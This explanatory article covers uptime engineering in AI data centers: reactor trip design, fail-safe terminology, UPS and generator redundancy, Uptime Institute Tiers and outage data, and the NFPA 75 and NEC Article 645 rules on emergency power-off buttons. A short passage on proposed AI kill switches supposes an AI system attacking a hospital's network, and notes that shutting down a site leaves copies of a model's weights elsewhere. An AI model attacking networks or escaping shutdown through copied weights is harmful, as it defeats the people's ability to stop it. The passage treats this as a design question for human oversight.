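# Uptime engineering and emergency power-off in AI data centers

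## Two opposite ways to design for a loss of power

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Uptime engineering keeps those computers running when something breaks, especially when the electricity supply fails. An emergency power-off (EPO) control, usually a red button by the exit, does the opposite by disconnecting the computers and cooling in a room. Many data centers have both, so a single button can cut the power that a great deal of equipment is there to maintain.

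Designers of dangerous machinery often take the opposite approach. They design a machine to stop when it loses power, and they count the stop as protection. Whether an AI data center could or should work this way depends on a few ideas from safety engineering, which are easiest to see in a nuclear reactor.

### Rods that fall when the current stops

A nuclear reactor makes heat by a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so dropping them fully into the core stops the reaction. In the US EPR, a large reactor design for the American market, 89 electromagnetic drives on top of the reactor vessel hold the rods up and move them. If the drives lose current, gravity pulls the rods in. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* therefore classes the power supply to the drives' coils as not safety-related. The supply doesn't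 have to be guaranteed, because losing it causes the shutdown that safety requires.

Engineers call this arrangement *de-energize to trip*, where "trip" means shut down. A live circuit keeps the machine running, so any loss of power or signal stops it. In an *energize to trip* design, the stop itself needs power and a working circuit, so a broken circuit leaves the machine running. The terms also cover compressed air and hydraulic pressure, according to Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy. A truck's air brakes, for example, are de-energize to trip, because air pressure holds the brakes off and springs clamp them on if a hose bursts.

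If a wire in the stop circuit is cut, a de-energize-to-trip machine shuts down immediately, and staff look for the cause. An energize-to-trip machine keeps running, and the fault may go unnoticed for years until someone presses the stop button and it doesn't work.

A shutdown system can go wrong in two ways. A *false trip* is a shutdown that happens when nothing called for it, and a *failure on demand* is a failure to shut down when something does call for it. *Energise to trip?*, a set of slides by the British safety consultants Foord and Howard, shows how the choice of design affects which fault is more common, using the example of a relay, a switch operated by a small current. In 80% of relay failures the contacts no longer close the circuit, in 10% the coil fails, and in 10% the contacts short together, so about nine failures in ten leave the circuit broken. In a de-energize-to-trip circuit,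 about 90 of every 100 relay failures therefore cause a false trip, while 10 leave the machine running when it should stop. In an energize-to-trip circuit, about 90 disable the shutdown without anybody noticing, and 10 cause a false trip.

That is a strong argument for de-energize to trip wherever running is dangerous, and Kenexis describes that design as the most common and preferred approach. But the argument covers only broken circuits, and other parts fail differently. In the same slides, the most common valve fault, at 60%, is "passing", where fluid gets through a valve that should be shut. If a plant stops its process by closing a valve, neither circuit design protects against this fault.

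Kenexis accepts that energize to trip can suit a plant where nuisance shutdowns are themselves harmful. But according to Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety*, the stop may need backup power, staff must test it more often, and any estimate of its chance of failing has to include the power supply. Foord and Howard similarly conclude that engineers can make energize to trip work, but that it is more complex and gives them more ways to get it wrong.

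De-energize to trip does not guarantee a stop either. On February 22, 1983, and again three days later, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically. The protection system sent its signal, but both trip breakers, the switches that cut the current to the control rods, stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear in improperly maintained relays that should have released the breakers.

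The regulator then required plants designed by two manufacturers to connect the automatic trip to another coil on each breaker, which opens the breaker when current flows through it. Their trip systems, textbook examples of de-energize-to-trip design, thus gained an energize-to-trip backup.

Reactor designers also work to prevent false trips, which needlessly take a power station off the grid. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* explains that they fit several sensors and signal channels so that one failed sensor or relay does not shut down a healthy reactor. In Babcock & Wilcox reactors, the current that holds up the rods comes from a main and a secondary source, and both must lose power before the rods fall, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*.

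False trips still happen, often because of the people checking the equipment. INL's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* covers 16 trips that came from reactor protection systems, the overwhelming majority during maintenance or testing. In five of the 16, half of the trip logic had already tripped without anyone knowing, so testing the other half completed the shutdown. A computing facility that stays on only while it receives a live signal would have the same problem, so both the signal and the people who test it would have to be very dependable.

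### Safe for what

Engineers commonly call the falling rods *fail-safe*, a term that is less informative than it seems. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure", with a note that engineers should define the safe conditions for each application. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) is stricter. It gives the term meaning only for a stated kind of failure in a stated situation, and requires that the failure lead directly to safety. A system that reaches safety by starting a backup does not qualify, which would rule out a data center that keeps running on its generators during a blackout.

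Lighthouse engineers used "fail-safe" to mean nearly the opposite of its reactor sense. IALA's *Fail safe*, an entry from an older edition of the international lighthouse authorities' dictionary, defines a fail-safe system as one that keeps providing its service after a fault, but without remote or automatic control. This is probably because the danger with a lighthouse is that its lamp goes out.

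Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, compared the rival definitions in use among car engineers and proposed a cleaner set. They begin with the *safe state*, a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults *f* they then give the system a score, *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job;
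- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer doing its job;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

A system is fail-safe for faults that score 0, provided it has moved to a well-defined condition. It is *fail-operational* for faults that score 1 and leave its performance at least as good as the specification for a healthy system, and *fail-degraded* if it continues safely below that level, like a car that can still drive home at reduced speed. The score applies only to particular faults, so a reactor can be fail-safe for a lost power supply but not for a worn relay, as Salem showed.

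Fail-operational design is a safety aim in its own right, and for some machines it is the only one available. An airliner at cruising height has no safe stopped state. If the computers that move its wing and tail surfaces switched themselves off at the first fault, the crew could lose control. Designers therefore fit several computers, and the system compares their outputs, drops any computer whose output differs from the rest, and continues with the others. Aviation rules require failures with worse outcomes to be less likely, and catastrophic failures must be extremely improbable.

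One machine can also combine the two aims. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors. A motor that develops a fault stops applying torque, which makes that motor fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that torque, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A data center has the same layers, since a faulty power unit can switch itself off while other units take over its load. The term "fail-safe" is therefore unclear unless it is applied to a specific level, such as a chip, a room, or the service that people outside receive.

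Reactor designers treat running as the hazard, whereas data center designers treat stopping as the hazard because hospital records, card payments or ambulance dispatch may depend on the computers. Their work is closer to that of aircraft engineers. They install batteries and generators to make the data center fail-operational, meaning that it keeps running after a failure. A false trip would cause an outage, which could itself harm people.

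Stolte and colleagues report a remark by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that a safe state is a condition of the object under control, not of the computer controlling it. Whether it is safe to switch off a computer depends on what is relying on it, or what it is doing, at the time.

### What an AI data center contains

An AI data center trains and runs AI models. Most of its processors are graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at the same time. They are packed into cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 GPUs. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centers. Storage drives hold the data and saved files, and a network of cables and switches connects the processors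 so that thousands of them can share one job. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes their heat to water, which carries it outdoors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest, costs $32 billion for construction and computing equipment and needs about as much electricity as Seattle.

In *training*, software exposes a model to huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers inside it until it learns the patterns. The most important of these numbers are the *weights*, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Serving* a model, or inference, means using the trained weights to answer new requests. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-language guide that a US government commission wrote for Congress, describes training as often the most computation-intensive part of building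 a model.

When a training run stops suddenly, it loses time and its most recent progress, but engineers can resume it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, and nobody outside is waiting for its next step. When a served model stops, its users are left without answers at once. Epoch AI says AI sites have backup power because a steady supply makes the best use of a huge investment in equipment. That commercial reason is a much weaker case for uninterrupted power than an airliner has. The case would be better for a model that doctors or dispatchers relied on.

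### Where the reactor comparison breaks down

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because the products of fission continue to decay. The US National Academies put this heat at up to about 6% of the reactor's licensed power just after shutdown. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, notes that it falls below 1% within a day, but that 1% of a large plant's output is still 30 million watts.

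At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the trip worked. A report by the Government of Japan records that Unit 3 shut down automatically at 14:47, after the earthquake, with all its control rods in the core. The tsunami then cut off the electric power, and the accident followed from the failure to remove the remaining heat, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Calculation of Decay Heat Causing Core Meltdown* (2013). A loss of power that drops the rods also stops electric cooling pumps. In the IAEA's terms, such a reactor is fail-safe against lost power for the chain reaction but not for the leftover heat.

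A data center is in one respect easier to stop than a reactor, because a processor has no equivalent of decay heat. Without power it makes no new heat, so it cannot melt when the coolant pump stops too.

The stop is also less final. Cutting the power erases the working copy of the weights in the processors' memory but not the copy on disk, and anyone who holds a copy can load it again, in the same building or in another one with suitable chips. Two of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected address part of this problem by requiring a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until something outside it, such as an external reset, releases it. Similarly, an AI facility is in a *halted state* when its processors have no power and cannot restart without a deliberate human act, though this does not affect copies of the weights elsewhere.

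US policymakers have recently proposed requiring "AI kill switches". *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares these proposals to the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, and warns that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. Engineers can usually identify a refinery's safe state before they start designing its circuits, but they cannot yet do so with the same confidence for an AI facility. A hospital that depends on a model running there would want the power kept on, while a hospital whose network is under attack by an AI system running there would want it cut.

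## How a data center keeps running when the grid fails

Data center designers build almost entirely for users that want the power kept on, such as a hospital, and they expect blackouts. Traver's *Mission Related*, a 2017 set of slides from the Uptime Institute, counts a loss of utility power as an expected event, like a hot day, and reserves the word "outage" for a loss of the computers. The Institute is an advisory company that wrote the industry's best-known reliability standard and certifies buildings against it. It also maintains, citing 20 years of incident data from more than 1,000 data centers, that on-site generation is the only reliable source of power. Designers who accept this treat the grid as a cheaper supply to use when it is available.

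### From the utility line to the server

Electricity usually reaches a large data center at thousands of volts, and transformers lower the voltage. *Switchgear*, a row of steel cabinets full of large circuit breakers, divides the supply among the parts of the building and cuts off any part that develops a short circuit. The power then passes through a *transfer switch*, which is connected to both the grid and diesel generators and moves its load from one source to the other when the first fails.

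The path then splits. Chillers and most pumps and fans usually take their power from this point. The computers get theirs through an *uninterruptible power supply* (UPS), which uses power electronics with batteries or a flywheel to carry the load until the generators start. A power distribution unit, a cabinet of smaller breakers, divides the UPS output into circuits for the rows of racks, and each server plugs into one of these circuits.

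In a well-protected data center, each server has two power cords connected to separate sources. Power Magazine's *Understanding Uptime Institute's Tier III Standard* describes the usual layout, in which sources A and B feed every rack through separate cables, breakers and switchgear. The server draws on both sources and keeps running if either fails. For a device with only one cord, designers can add a static transfer switch, which uses semiconductors instead of moving contacts to switch from A to B within milliseconds.

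The second power cord on servers dates from the 1990s. *Industry Standard Tier Classifications Define Site Infrastructure Performance*, an Uptime Institute white paper from the early 2000s by Turner, Seader and Brill, traces it to an idea that Brill, the Institute's founder, had in 1991. United Parcel Service then worked with IBM and other manufacturers to get dual-powered computers for a site it completed in 1994. The paper also reports that 98% of infrastructure failures occurred between the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the computer. A second UPS would not have helped a server whose only cord was connected to the failed wiring.

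### A blackout from start to finish

The times below are typical for a large site with diesel generators, though they vary with the equipment.

- At 0 seconds, the grid voltage collapses. The UPS batteries take over the computers' load with no gap. The chillers stop.
- Over the next 1 to 3 seconds, the controls wait, because many disturbances end by themselves in less than a second. Then they signal the generators to start.
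- At about 10 seconds, the first generator reaches full speed and connects to a shared set of copper bars. Each of the others adjusts its speed until its voltage rises and falls in step with the first, and only then connects. Engineers call this *synchronizing*. A generator that connected out of step could wreck itself.
- Between about 10 and 30 seconds, the transfer switch disconnects the dead grid and connects the generators. The UPS units move their load onto the engines gradually, since a sudden jump could slow or stall them. The chillers begin to restart.
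- For as long as the blackout lasts, the generators run the site and recharge the batteries. Power Magazine gives 12 hours of fuel as the minimum for a site of this kind.
- When the grid has been steady for a set time, often between 5 and 30 minutes, the transfer switch moves the load back. The batteries cover this second gap too. The generators run without load for a few minutes to cool, then stop.

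A single blackout requires two transfers, and either can fail. UPS batteries typically last from a few minutes to a quarter of an hour. If the generators start but the transfer switch sticks, the hall loses power when the batteries run out, even though the generators are still running.

After a power failure, a chiller can take several minutes to restart, while the computers keep producing as much heat as before. Traver lists continuous cooling of both the computers and the UPS rooms as a requirement for the highest class of site.

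### How a UPS avoids a gap

The batteries can take over without a gap only if the UPS is the right type. The Tri-Service Electrical Working Group's *TSEWG TP-19* (2019), an engineering paper for the US military, compares the main designs.

A *standby* UPS passes grid power straight to the load and switches to its battery when it detects a problem. Switching takes a few milliseconds, during which a server can usually run on the energy stored in its own power supply. A *line-interactive* UPS also passes grid power through, but it raises or lowers the voltage to correct drift, so it uses its battery less often.

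In a *double-conversion* UPS, a rectifier turns the grid's alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back into alternating current for the servers. The battery connects to the direct-current link between the rectifier and the inverter. When the grid fails, the rectifier stops and the battery feeds the inverter. No switch has to move, so the output continues without interruption.

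The working group rates the power reliability of standby units as fair, line-interactive units as very good and double-conversion units as excellent. Energy efficiency falls in the same order, from excellent for standby to fair for double conversion, because a double-conversion unit converts all the power twice, all year, even though the supply is bad for only a few minutes. If the conversions lose 5% of the power, a UPS system delivering 10 megawatts (MW) wastes about half a megawatt. Newer units have an economy mode that recovers much of this, typically by feeding the load from the grid while the supply is good, but this brings back some of the weakness of the standby design.

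A UPS can also develop an internal fault, so designers add a *static bypass*, a semiconductor switch that then connects the load directly to the incoming supply. The servers keep running but lose their battery protection. In one common layout, each of several UPS modules has its own bypass, and all of them must switch together. The module with the fault signals the others, which follow in about 2 milliseconds.

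The bypass also helps clear short circuits. If a short circuit occurs beyond the UPS, the inverter may not be able to supply enough current to open the nearest breaker, and the voltage sags for every server on the system. The UPS then switches to bypass so that the grid can drive a much larger current into the fault and trip the breaker. The working group warns that each module detects the fault separately, so if the modules do not all react at once, a single bypass switch may have to carry most of the current.

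For planned work, technicians route power around the whole unit using the maintenance bypass, a separate set of hand-operated breakers. A system of keys forces them to connect the new path before they disconnect the old one. Extra breakers let them isolate more of the equipment, but the working group warns that adding breakers also complicates the switching.

A UPS is therefore designed to leave its load powered if it fails while the grid is healthy, whereas a reactor's control rods are designed to fall when they lose power. Anyone who wants to stop the computers by shutting down the UPS must also block the bypass.

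### Spare units and second sets

Engineers describe redundancy by comparing the equipment a site has with the equipment it needs. *N* is just enough for the load, *N+1* adds one spare unit, and *2N* means two complete independent sets.

In an example data hall, the computers draw 10 MW and each UPS module is rated at 1 MW. Cooling and losses add another 2.5 MW, and each generator supplies 2.5 MW.

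| Scheme | UPS modules | Generators | Normal load on each UPS module | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 | 5 | 100% | Nothing |
| N+1 | 11 | 6 | 91% | Any one module and any one generator |
| 2N | 20 | 10 | 50% | Everything on one side |

The N+1 hall keeps running if one module fails, but all 11 modules feed the same output bars and cables, so a fault there shuts down the whole hall. In the 2N hall, ten modules feed every server's A cord and ten others feed its B cord. If side A fails, the modules on side B immediately go from half load to full load.

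This works only while the hall draws no more than 10 MW. Suppose the owner adds racks until it draws 11 MW. Each module normally runs at only 55% of its capacity, but when one side fails, the other has to carry 110%. If it shuts down from overload, the whole hall stops.

Real sites often mix the schemes. Power Magazine describes a project in Vietnam with two main supplies, either of which can take over from the other. If both fail, two generators carry the load and a third is on standby in case one breaks, which is an N+1 arrangement where N is two. The site also has two UPS systems, and the second takes over if the first fails.

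Another arrangement is the isolated redundant UPS, in which a second unit stands by to supply the load through the first one's bypass. According to the working group, the two units need no control wiring between them and can come from different manufacturers. But the standby unit must accept the full load in one step, and the arrangement still has many single points of failure.

### Availability and what two paths add

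*Availability* is the share of time a facility delivers service. Engineers calculate it from the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Suppose a power path runs for 10,000 hours on average before it fails, and repairs take 10 hours. Its availability is 10,000/10,010, or 99.9%, which means about 8.8 hours of downtime a year.

Reliability is a different measure. ABB, the electrical equipment maker, defines it as a function that falls the longer a system runs. The chance of running for a time *t* without any failure is e^(−*t*/MTBF). This path has about a 42% chance of running for a year (8,760 hours) without a failure. A path can work 99.9% of the time and still be more likely than not to fail at least once a year. The number of failures matters because computers take time to recover. Turner and colleagues allow up to four hours to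 restore services after a site outage, even if the power returns instantly.

If a server can run on either of two such paths, and they fail independently, it loses power only when both are down:

A(two paths) = 1 − (1 − A)²

If two redundant power paths are each available 99.9% of the time, their combined availability is, on paper, 99.9999%. Mission Critical Magazine's *Defining data center availability* translates these "six nines" into 32 seconds of downtime a year.

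The formula fails if the same event can take out both paths. Suppose that 5% of each path's downtime comes from shared causes, such as a fire, a flaw in control software that both sides use, or a technician who carries out the same wrong procedure on each. The expected share of time without power is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 27 minutes a year instead of 32 seconds. Shared causes account for 98% of that, so a third path with the same weaknesses would gain almost nothing. The owner would do better to separate the two paths more thoroughly, for instance by putting them in different rooms or buying their controls from different suppliers.

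An emergency power-off button that cuts both power paths is a deliberately installed common cause of failure. Adding generators cannot raise the site's availability above the limit set by outages the button causes.

### The four Tiers

The Uptime Institute's standard classifies data centers by the disruptions they can withstand. Each class includes the requirements of the one below it (Uptime Institute, 2021).

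- *Tier I* has a UPS, a generator and dedicated cooling, so it can survive a grid failure. It has no spare units and only one path. Turner and colleagues say that such a site should shut down completely once a year for maintenance.
- *Tier II* adds spare units, such as extra UPS modules, pumps and generators. It can survive the loss of some components, but work on its single path still stops the computers.
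- *Tier III* can survive any planned work. Staff can take every component and every path out of service in turn, down to individual valves and electrical panels, without stopping the computers. An unplanned failure or a mistake can still cause an outage.
- *Tier IV* can survive any single unplanned failure, along with whatever else that failure brings down. Its two active paths run through separate compartments, and the site responds to faults without human help.

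Siemens' *The quest for 99.999%*, a 2025 brochure, summarizes the Tier IV equipment rule as "N after any failure". The hall in the example would need ten working UPS modules after the worst single fault, which a 2N layout provides with 20 modules. In their older paper, Turner and colleagues described Tier IV as two UPS systems, each with its own spare module, which would mean 22 modules.

According to Traver, Tier III and Tier IV sites need generators that can carry the design load with no limit on running hours, while ordinary standby generators are acceptable only in Tiers I and II. The Uptime Institute certifies a finished building only after tests that end with its staff cutting the power.

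Sellers of data center equipment often quote an availability percentage for each Tier, from 99.671% to 99.995%. The figures come from the white paper by Turner and colleagues, who describe them as actual results from many sites. According to an appendix published by 7x24 Exchange, an association of data center professionals, the Institute derived the figures for Tiers I to III much more simply, from round assumptions about maintenance and failures. The table combines these assumptions with the Tier IV assumption and the construction costs in the white paper.

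| Tier | Planned shutdowns | Failures, at 4 hours each | Hours down per year | Availability | Build cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Two of 12 hours a year | 1.2 a year | 28.8 | 99.671% | $10,000 |
| II | One of 18 hours a year | 1 a year | 22.0 | 99.749% | $11,000 |
| III | None | 1 in 2.5 years | 1.6 | 99.982% | $20,000 |
| IV | None | 1 in 5 years | 0.8 | 99.991% | $22,000 |

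Two of the figures Turner and colleagues published conflict with their other numbers. Their text gives 99.741% for Tier II, which Power Magazine repeats, but their table gives 99.749%, which matches 22 hours of downtime a year. The 99.741% is probably a misprint. For Tier IV, they give 99.995%, or 0.4 hours of downtime a year, but they also report that the same data include four perfect years and one year at 99.954%. That year had about four hours of downtime, which averages 0.8 hours a year over the five years, or 99.991%. The Siemens brochure uses 0.8 hours.

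The percentages also combine planned and unplanned downtime. Of the 28.8 hours for Tier I, 24 are planned maintenance, which the owner can schedule for when demand is low. Most of the apparent improvement from Tier II to Tier III likewise comes from removing an 18-hour planned shutdown.

The Uptime Institute no longer endorses any of these numbers, though Siemens and Power Magazine still print them. In 2009 it removed all references to expected downtime per year from the Tier standard, reasoning that the way staff run a site can have a huge effect on availability, however good the design. A later Institute article describes the early figures as no longer relevant and cites its chief technology officer, Chris Brown, as saying that Tiers and "nines" have no direct relationship.

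Construction mistakes are another reason to distrust a percentage that depends only on the design. The Institute says builders carry out more than 85% of data center designs incorrectly. It sells the inspections that find such mistakes, so it has a financial interest in a high figure, but even a much lower rate would leave many sites with less redundancy than their drawings show.

The cost figures are about 20 years old, have a stated margin of 30%, and exclude land, design fees and interest. At those prices, the power and cooling for a 10 MW hall would have cost about $100 million at Tier I, $110 million at Tier II, $200 million at Tier III and $220 million at Tier IV, plus $220 per square foot of computer floor at every Tier. The ratios between Tiers are probably more useful now than the dollar amounts. Moving from Tier II to Tier III, which adds the second path, raises the cost by about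 80%, while moving from Tier III to Tier IV raises it by only 10%.

### Why a Tier IV site may still have an off button

A Tier IV site must keep its computers running through most human errors, such as a technician opening the wrong breaker. But Traver's slides list exceptions, starting with emergency power-off (EPO) activations. The list has separate entries for accidental activation, sabotage, some discharges of the fire suppression system and failure to connect the computers properly. According to the slides, "Operation of the EPO system" may disrupt even a Tier IV site.

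Turner and colleagues explain that fire and electrical safety codes can require an emergency power-off control, so redundancy can't remove the risk that somebody will use it. Their Tier IV availability figure assumes that outages come only from a fire alarm or an emergency power-off, and happen no more than once every five years. They expect only the top 10% of Tier IV sites to do that well.

Uptime Institute's *Tier Myths and Misconceptions* (2010) recommends avoiding emergency power-off wherever possible because accidental activation is a proven cause of downtime, and maintains that other measures can protect people equally well. Where a code or local authority requires emergency power-off, a site can still meet its Tier if staff can maintain the system without disturbing the computers. A site might therefore keep its Tier IV rating even if a regulator required a different kind of facility-wide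 stop, although accidental activations would still count as outages for customers.

### What still causes outages

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), the Institute's yearly study of outages, draws on two surveys. The first, from the second quarter of 2025, covered more than 800 operators, and the second, from February and March 2026, covered more than 450 operators and 500 vendors. The study also includes 122 outages collected from news and other public reports in 2025, a source whose accuracy the Institute rates as poor. The survey answers are anonymous and self-reported, and some questions drew fewer than 100 replies. The study does not yet focus on dedicated AI sites, most of which opened only recently and some of which have far less backup.

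Outages have become less common. In the 2025 survey, half of 754 operators reported an impactful outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. About one in ten of those outages was serious or severe, so roughly one operator in 20 had an outage that bad.

Power problems are still the leading cause, at 45% of the most recent impactful outages. The share was 54% a year earlier, but the drop may be chance, because only 96 operators answered the question in 2025 and the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

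In the 2026 survey, 129 respondents who had suffered a major power-related outage named up to three common root causes. The most common were UPS failure (39%), failure of the transfer switch from the utility (34%) and generator failure (28%). These three devices have to work in turn during a blackout. If a generator doesn't start when the grid fails, operators naturally blame the generator rather than the grid. The survey also leaves out every blackout that the devices handled successfully, so its figures don't show that they do more harm than good.

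Backup equipment can also cause outages. In 2025, a lithium-ion battery overheated while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility. The resulting fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Donnellan and colleagues say lithium-ion UPS batteries have clearly contributed to a gradual rise in major data center fires, though they add that the rise may partly reflect the opening of new sites.

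Human error contributes to most outages. Of 220 respondents, 92% said it had played at least a minor part in their significant outages, most commonly through staff failing to follow procedures. Late in 2025, a procedural error during maintenance stopped the chillers at a CyrusOne data center used by the exchange operator CME, and the resulting 11-hour outage disrupted trading around the world. In the 2025 survey, 87% of 98 operators said that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented their latest impactful outage. Hindsight probably made prevention seem easier than it would have been, but the answers support the Institute's decision to stop predicting availability from a design.

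Outages cost enough to explain the spending on redundancy. Among 94 operators, 57% put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and 20% put it above $1 million. These are the operators' own estimates, and they include lost opportunities and damage to reputation, which are hard to price.

The share of outages that operators blamed on fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points in a year, though in a sample of 96 that is only about six people. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that wider use of the systems and accidental activations may both have contributed.

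## What NFPA 75 and NEC Article 645 require

Emergency power-off buttons in American data centers stem mostly from two National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) documents. NFPA 75 is a fire-protection standard for computer rooms, and Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NEC) covers their wiring. Neither document requires every data center to have a button, and an owner can usually leave it out legally.

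### The Pentagon fire of 1959

On July 2, 1959, a fire broke out in a basement room of the Pentagon where an Air Force statistical office ran its computers. The room had no sprinklers. Arlington Fire Journal's *Pentagon Fire* (2005) puts the first alarm at 10:45 a.m. and the call to the county fire department at 11:16. The crews' breathing sets lasted 30 minutes, and it took 20 minutes to reach the fire and get back out. Stacks of magnetic tape reignited after the crews had put them out. The fire ended only when firefighters broke through the concourse with jackhammers to release the heat.

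More than 300 firefighters responded to the 1959 Pentagon fire and over 30 went to hospital, according to *The Pentagon Goes Up in Flames, 1959* (2015), a local history by the Washington public broadcaster WETA. The fire burned 7,000 tapes of classified data. IBM, which had leased the computers to the Pentagon, told officials to send them to the dump.

*U.S. Defence Secrets Lost in Big Fire*, an N.Z. Press Association wire report from the next day, put the loss at $30 million, but NFPA later estimated it at more than $7 million. The lower figure fits better with WETA's account, in which officials a month later counted $690,000 of government property, plus "many millions" of IBM equipment.

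Accounts also differ on the cause. WETA, relying on an August 1959 newspaper, reports that officials traced the fire to a temporary light bulb that a workman had left on, which ignited a fiberboard ceiling. IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure* (2017), a set of slides for engineers, attributes the fire to magnetic tape stored too close to a lamp. WETA's version rests on better evidence, but the computers did not start the fire in either account. The firefighters complained of smoke, heat, the late alarm and a guard who had them connect their hoses half a mile away. None of these accounts mentions live equipment as a problem, so a power-off button would probably have made little difference.

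The fire led to a standard. NFPA adopted it tentatively in 1961 and fully in 1962, according to *Updates, changes to NFPA 75 affect data centers*, a Consulting-Specifying Engineer article by a member of the standard's committee.

### Firefighters or property?

People in the industry give two explanations for the emergency power-off button. The more familiar one is that it protects firefighters. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* describes it as a way for them to shut off the power quickly. Some sites connect it to the fire alarm panel so that the power goes off before the sprinklers start, which reduces the risk of electric shock.

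The other explanation is that the button protects property. NFPA 75's statement of purpose supports this, since it covers only the protection of computer equipment and computer areas "from damage by fire or its associated effects", such as smoke and water. A 2021 post on the NANOG network engineers' mailing list, *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, traces the idea to IBM. According to the post, IBM published building specifications for its mainframe rooms in the 1950s and wanted to wire them in ways that the electrical code did not normally allow. The button was one of the conditions for allowing this. The post is weak evidence for what IBM intended 60 years earlier, but the code still allows such wiring in exchange for the button.

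Property protection is probably the older purpose of these rules, but the current versions also serve firefighters by requiring a control that emergency responders can reach. If the main purpose is to protect property, an owner should be able to avoid the rule more easily, because someone who risks only their own computers can reasonably decide that an outage would be worse than a fire. That reasoning is much weaker if firefighters are at risk while spraying water into a room with live equipment. The exceptions in both documents mostly reflect the goal of protecting property, though they add some protection for fire crews.

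### Who writes the rules and who makes them law

NFPA's committees revise each document every few years. Anyone can propose a change, and the committee votes on a first draft, takes public comments and then prepares a second draft. Employees of Microsoft, Honeywell, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Army Corps of Engineers submitted some of the latest proposals for NFPA 75. Code-Making Panel 12 handles Article 645 as well as other subjects, including cranes, elevators, X-ray equipment and pipe organs.

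NFPA's requirements become law only when a state, county or city adopts a particular edition, often late and with amendments. Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, adopted the 2023 NEC in July 2025 and brought it into force on January 11, 2026, according to its *2023 NEC Amendments* (2025). Two data centers under construction in the same month can therefore be subject to different editions.

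NFPA 75 is less binding than the electrical code. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* notes that it is law only where a local jurisdiction adopts it. But an insurance policy can still require an owner to comply, because insurers use the standard to approve computer rooms, according to *NFPA 75-2024* (2024), an analysis by the product-safety company UL Solutions.

Even then, the owner's risk assessment decides whether the standard applies, and the presence of computers alone is not enough. In a proposal that NFPA (2026) published, Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire-protection company, calls such assessments "often poorly executed" and suggests replacing them with fixed thresholds. The standard would apply to any computer room that exceeds 1,000 square feet, draws at least 500 kilowatts in total, or has a rack that draws at least 30 kilowatts. A single standard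 Nvidia rack draws far more than 30 kilowatts, so it would bring an AI data center under the standard.

### The bargain in Article 645

Chapter 3 of the electrical code sets the ordinary rules for wiring a building. They are strict about wiring in spaces that carry air, because fans can spread the smoke if cables burn. They suit computer rooms poorly because many have hundreds of cables under a raised floor, where cooling air often flows too. Article 645 relaxes these rules by, for example, letting a builder run power cords under the floor, and use general-purpose data cables there if an automatic system protects the space from fire.

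In return, the room must meet six conditions:

1. It has a means of disconnecting the power that complies with section 645.10.
2. It has its own heating and cooling system, or shares one that has dampers where the ducts enter the room. A damper is a metal plate that closes a duct to block fire or smoke.
3. All the computer and communications equipment in it is "listed", meaning that a recognized testing body has certified it.
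4. Only the people who maintain and operate the equipment can enter.
5. Fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings separate it from the rest of the building.
6. It contains only electrical equipment and wiring associated with the computer room.

*Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, calls the power-off system the "cost" of the more flexible wiring. The extra cable in the air space adds some fire risk, which the system reduces by letting trained staff cut the power quickly.

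### What the control must do

Section 645.10 requires an approved means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room or in a designated zone. "Approved" means acceptable to the local authority, usually a building or fire official. A similar means must disconnect the cooling systems that serve only that room or zone, and it must also close the required dampers. Stopping the fans keeps them from feeding air to a fire and carrying smoke elsewhere.

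One button may shut off both the computers and the cooling. If the owner prefers separate controls, they must be next to each other, clearly marked, and easy for authorized staff and emergency responders to reach during a fire. The location needs official approval but no longer has to be by the exit, or even inside the room. A cover or other protection against accidental use is optional.

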